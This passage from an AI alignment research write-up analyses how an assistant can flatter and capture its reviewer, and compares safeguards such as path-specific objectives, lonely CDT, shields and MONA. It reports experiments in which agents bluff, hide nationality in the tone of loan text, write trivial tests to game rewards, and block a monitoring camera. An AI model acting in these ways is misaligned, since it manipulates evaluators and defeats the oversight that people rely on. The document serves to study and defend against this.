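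Freezing it once fails badly if she is already captured, because the assistant will go on flattering her even after she recovers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the same problem with an imaginary user called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he came to believe in them he would want to see them all the time. A system that always serves the preferences Bob had at the start will leave him alone if it starts serving him before his conversion. If it starts afterwards, its best policy is to keep him a believer and to convert him again if he ever recovers by chance. Periodically asking Bob about his preferences may not help, since as a believer he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

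Freezing the preferences an agent serves also doesn't stop it from changing the evaluator's real ones. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition turns him into an unhappy poet who wishes he were something else.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The one closest to a path-specific objective judges each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system. For a reviewer who would recover if left alone, this is better than holding her state fixed, but it does not reward helping her become a better judge than she would have become by herself. A stricter objective allows only policies that leave her preferences to develop exactly as they would have without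 the system. This would rule out flattery, but in most of their examples it leads the system to do nothing.

### Experiments with path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues tested a frozen-state baseline in the toy world mentioned earlier, where a person blocks a short path beside a river. The long way earns 1 point and the short path earns 10. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its options as though the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way and earns 1. The lower score is intended, because the reward leaves out the harm to the person. If the score also subtracted 11 for pushing the person, the standard agent would get −1 and the path-specific agent would still get 1.

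Farquhar and colleagues then made the path-specific agent act at random one time in ten. It sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then deliberately took the short path. Its average score rose to 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty for barging. They think designers often want an agent to adapt to a changed situation like this. In this world, adapting does no further harm, because taking the short path doesn't push anyone in. The assistant's case is worse, because flattering a captured reviewer also keeps her captured.

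Farquhar and colleagues' other experiment used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who liked their recommendations came back more often, and all users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. A population of neural networks learned to predict clicks, and every so often copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful. This selection rewarded networks that made their users more predictable. To remove that reward, the researchers scored the networks as if users' preferences had stayed at their initial values, changed as they would under random recommendations, or followed a simple rule for natural drift.

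All three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and the version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. None of them stopped the drift, which occurred even when the recommendations were completely random. Accurate recommendations increased it because they showed users the same topics more often. These users' preferences lack the stability that path-specific objectives require. The simulation doesn't show which baseline is safest for the assistant, because the baselines would differ most for users the system had already captured, and the simulation didn't start with such users.

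*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests path-specific training in two signalling games. In one, an army that is strong 90% of the time chooses whether to defend or retreat while an enemy watches. A weak army would rather retreat, but without any safeguard it learned to defend in order to appear strong. When the researchers removed the link from the army's choice to the enemy's decision, the weak army learned to retreat.

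In the other game, one player sees a hidden number and earns points mainly when a second player guesses it correctly. Influencing the second player is the only way to score, so the path-specific agent learned nothing. An assistant would also learn nothing if its summary could affect its mark only by changing the reviewer's state.

Sahbane and colleagues got the best honest policy in both games with a shield, which rejects any deceptive policy during training and keeps the best safe one found so far. The shield needs a safe policy to start from, and it tests every possible situation, which would be impractical outside small games. It also relies on a definition of deception that requires intent. An agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently when that outcome was guaranteed. For example, a weak army would retreat if it were certain to be left alone, so its bluff is intentional.

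This test would miss the flattering assistant if applied to the reviewer's capture. If her capture were certain, flattery would still score 8 and honesty 6, so the assistant would have no reason to change its behaviour. Self-fulfilling manipulation requires this kind of payoff. A shield for the assistant would therefore have to check for the effect on the reviewer, whatever the assistant intended.

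### Assuming the worst about the evaluator

Shimi and Hubinger considered a pessimistic variant of lonely CDT, called Nash LCDT, in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. After cutting its links to other agents, a Nash LCDT agent assumes that they will do whatever gives it the least utility. In the running example, whichever summary the assistant writes, it would get the fewest points from a sound reviewer, who gives 4 for honesty and 1 for flattery. The assistant is therefore honest regardless of what it expects of itself or how many points a captured reviewer would give for flattery.

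This works only because the sound reviewer is stricter than the captured one. If a captured reviewer gave plain summaries 0 points because she missed the compliments, the worst case would be 0 for honesty and 1 for flattery, so the assistant would flatter. It would also flatter under the reversed payoffs used in earlier sections, where a sound reviewer gives flattery 4 and honesty 1.

Shimi and Hubinger rejected the variant for other reasons. When a human approves or disapproves of the agent's answers, the agent assumes that the human will give it the lowest possible score whatever it says, so it has no reason to prefer any answer. The assistant would have the same problem if its graph represented the whole reviewer, including how she marks, as a single node. Shimi and Hubinger also doubted that such a pessimistic agent could be competitive, remarking that paranoid people are seldom very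 productive. A related variant, Nash CDT, lets the hostile agents see the agent's choice before they respond, and has the same problems.

Carroll and colleagues propose a milder safeguard, in which a policy is acceptable only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every possible set of preferences. The designer then picks an acceptable policy that no other policy beats under every set. The result for the assistant depends on what counts as inaction. If it means handing in nothing, which scores 0, flattery passes because it scores 1 with a sound reviewer and 8 with a captured one. Honesty passes too, and neither summary beats the other with both reviewers, so the rule permits both. If inaction means handing in a plain honest summary, flattery fails because it scores lower than honesty with the sound reviewer, and only honesty remains. So this safeguard, like a path-specific objective,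 works best when the designer can name a trustworthy default.

### Marking before capture, or marking differently

A designer can also keep the baseline and change how the assistant gets its feedback. Uesato and colleagues describe a scheme where the agent sends a supervisor a written proposal, and the supervisor scores it before the agent carries it out. The supervisor therefore scores a plan to tamper with the feedback before the tampering happens. In the running example, a sound reviewer would give 1 point to a proposal to flatter her and 4 to a proposal to be honest.

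The scheme has two weaknesses when the act is itself a piece of writing. First, the proposal may flatter the reviewer as effectively as the summary would. Second, even if proposals are harmless, the previous summary may already have captured her. If its effects last until she scores the next proposal, the probability that she is captured at that point is again $0.1+0.8p$, where $p$ is the rate at which the assistant has been flattering, and both equilibria return. Using a fresh reviewer for each proposal would prevent this second problem.

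Uesato and colleagues consider this scheme impractical because the supervisor has to respond before every action. They proposed decoupled approval to avoid this delay, but it leaves both equilibria in place here because capture raises the mark for flattery more than the mark for honesty.

The designer can try to shrink the 2-point advantage that a captured reviewer gives flattery over honesty. The manipulative equilibrium disappears if this advantage falls below one third of a point. An independent check can also remove the equilibrium, provided the reviewer's capture doesn't affect it. Suppose a second person, whom the assistant cannot influence, deducts points for flattery whatever the reviewer thinks. A deduction of just over 1.5 points is enough, because flattery leads by 1.5 points when the assistant is certain it will flatter. The second person could instead mark both summaries as a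 sound reviewer would, but those marks would have to count for more than a third of the total to remove the equilibrium.

Making the reviewer harder to capture also removes the manipulative equilibrium. If flattery captures her with probability below 0.6, even an assistant that is certain it will flatter prefers to be honest. This limit depends on the marks she gives, and falls to about 0.43 if a captured reviewer gives flattery 10 points. A reviewer who expects flattery and checks more carefully can lower the probability this far, if she still checks once captured.

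### MONA and approval-based training

Recent work on approval has mostly tackled a different problem, in which an agent manipulates its evaluator now in order to score better later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step $i$, training favours the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

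where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count. The agent can learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

The Google DeepMind team tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored well in training but badly on a separate set of good tests. A model trained with MONA scored lower in training but higher on the good tests.

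In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The data were built so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, making an English applicant's finances sound worse than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

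The third setting was Camera Dropbox, a grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, while the fully myopic agent did the task as intended.

MONA does not protect the reviewer in the running example, because a single summary both captures her and gets the inflated mark. Farquhar and colleagues state that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, and that MONA can't solve sycophancy within a single response. Under MONA, the assistant would value flattery at 7.3 and honesty at 4.2, as an ordinary CDT agent does.

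Myopic learning helps when the effect of manipulation is delayed. Suppose flattery softens the reviewer only after she has marked the summary, so each mark depends partly on the previous summary. If the reviewer starts out sound, three flattering summaries earn 15.6 points on average and three honest ones earn 12.4, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours flattery from the start. A myopic learner compares only the first marks, 4 for honesty and 1 for flattery, and has no reason to give up 3 points to soften her.

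Over a long series of summaries, however, the delayed case has the same two equilibria as before. The probability that the reviewer is captured when a summary arrives is $0.1+0.8p$, where $p$ is how often the policy flatters. The myopic learner treats that state as given, so training pushes $p$ away from 0.625, as it does under decoupled approval. MONA's designers warn that their method removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't manipulate over several steps, and the delayed case is one way it could.

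How the overseer arrives at the approval also matters. In another test on the loan task, a frozen copy of the model gave the approval by reading the rewritten application and making the decision. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy's decisions came to depend on it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should reflect whether a plan *seems* good to the overseer, not what happens when someone carries it out. They rank six ways of producing approval, from an overseer predicting how they would finish the task themselves to one watching the real outcome. Approval based on the real outcome would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

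They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it may reduce performance and because better monitoring should still catch most problems. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, whose value the best human players didn't see in advance.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA with imperfect approval. In the results released with the original study, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs, while agents trained using MONA with exact approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers' estimates of how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best of the resulting agents also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

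This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, mostly with one run per configuration, while the original study used about a million steps. An agent that usually fails at its task has few chances to cheat, and with longer training the agents might have learned either to do the task or to cheat.

### Objections to lonely CDT

Designs that cut links to people in the agent's planning model also lose useful behaviour. For example, the lonely CDT agent is indifferent to human approval. In the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman thought LCDT could still work well where the reward came from a sensor and the people nearby were bystanders, since the agent would have little incentive to deceive them into helping.

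Shimi and Hubinger accept the loss and suggest using such agents as imitators. Their main example is an agent that reproduces the answers of an idealised human who can consult simulated copies of themselves, each of which can consult further copies. Imitation doesn't require the agent to influence the person it imitates.

Joe Collman raised a deeper problem with lonely CDT, which requires the agent to predict the same behaviour from a person whichever act it chooses. In his example, the agent can remark on the weather or burn a person's kite, and the person can move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily. If the agent burns the kite, it may be 99% sure that the kite no longer exists and 80% sure that the person is still flying it. Collman doubted that an agent could plan sensibly with such forecasts.

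Holtman replied that the model would still produce a score. It would predict a person miming, perhaps holding a string with nothing on the end. He agreed that the score might be badly wrong, but argued that a carefully chosen error can suppress a dangerous incentive while leaving the agent fairly good at its job. Hubinger also accepted the incoherence, because it arises only when the agent chooses an act and doesn't affect what the agent learns about the world. Collman suggested making the forecasts consistent by treating the person's set of available actions as part of the person. The agent would then predict that its attempt to burn the kite would fail, and that many of its other actions would do almost nothing.

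The assistant makes a similar but milder error. With an honest baseline, it imagines a reviewer who reads a flattering summary but reacts as if it were plain. This is unlikely but possible, and the resulting score of 1.7 is useful because it discourages flattery. In the kite case, no real situation matches the forecast. A designer who separates the reviewer's state from the rest of the world can avoid some of these contradictions by checking that every combination of state and act could occur.

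Collman also objected that the agent would accept terrible effects on people in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might, for example, delete itself to free some disk space, since it assumes that its future self will behave the same way regardless. Hubinger answered that the rule is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, which is a more modest aim than producing one with good values. If the agent is going to delete itself, it will do so in training, where its developers can see and correct the behaviour. They can then trust that the corrected behaviour isn't faked.

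Collman accepted that the rule removes the incentive to deceive, but doubted that developers could find a version that behaved well, since almost any goal would lead to harmful side effects. Hubinger pointed to imitation again. Collman replied that an accurate simulation of a person would contain agents, and the imitator would ignore its influence on them when it tried to improve the simulation. Hubinger called this a real concern. He hoped the imitator could simulate people without creating agents inside itself, but conceded that this might be impossible to do efficiently.

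Hubinger's answer about training is persuasive for an agent with a fixed baseline, because the agent's expectations of itself don't affect its choice. It is weaker for an agent that predicts itself. An assistant that starts training with a self-prediction of 0.5 is sincerely honest, but it will start to flatter if new training text or a misleading record later raises the self-prediction to 0.7. To find this fault, developers would have to test the assistant from a range of starting beliefs. They would also need someone other than the reviewer to read the summaries, because the flattery is visible there but a captured reviewer is badly placed to object to it.

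All of this assumes that the agent's model marks which parts of the world are agents. Shimi and Hubinger admit that their guarantees disappear if it doesn't. An agent that represents a person as a mechanism, with no part labelled as an agent, could manipulate the person as freely as it would any other machine. One commenter imagined such an agent reasoning that it can't influence people but has found some useful inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets". Shimi and Hubinger hope that a capable model will learn the concept of an agent by itself, or that it can copy the human habit of seeing agents everywhere. Holtman thought that even imperfect labels would suppress some manipulation. Path-specific objectives need labels too, but the designer chooses which variables to protect and has to find them in the agent's model.

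### Verdicts on the running example

The table uses the original marks unless it mentions others.

| Design | Manipulative equilibrium | Conditions and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate self-prediction, or a baseline learned from past conduct | Remains | Honest only from a self-prediction below 0.625 |
| Random baseline | Removed | Flattery returns if a captured reviewer gives it more than 9, or if most of the listed options are flattering |
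| Trusted honest baseline | Removed | The designer must simulate the reviewer, who must be less than 60% likely to be captured after an honest summary |
| Frozen present state | Removed if she is sound | Locks in flattery if she is captured |
| Lonely CDT with one node for the whole reviewer | No preference either way | The assistant ignores her approval altogether |
| Nash LCDT | Removed | A sound reviewer must be the stricter one, and her state must be separate from her marking |
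| Veto for every set of preferences | Removed if the default is an honest summary | Permits flattery if the default is no summary |
| Shield against manipulative policies | Removed if the check is reliable | A test based on intent can miss the flattery |
| Feedback on proposals | Removed with a fresh reviewer | The proposal itself must not capture her |
| Decoupled queries | Remains | Removed if capture raises every mark equally |
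| Smaller reward for flattery after capture | Removed | The captured reviewer's extra reward for flattery must be below one third of a point |
| Reviewer who is harder to capture | Removed | Flattery must capture her with probability below 0.6 |
| Reviewer who expects flattery | Removed if she responds strongly | A weak response only raises the threshold, and she must still check when captured |
| Noisy choice | Removed if there is enough noise | Some flattery remains, and sharper optimisation can bring the equilibrium back |
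| MONA | Remains | Flattery always pays if it takes effect before the mark; if it takes effect afterwards, both outcomes are stable |
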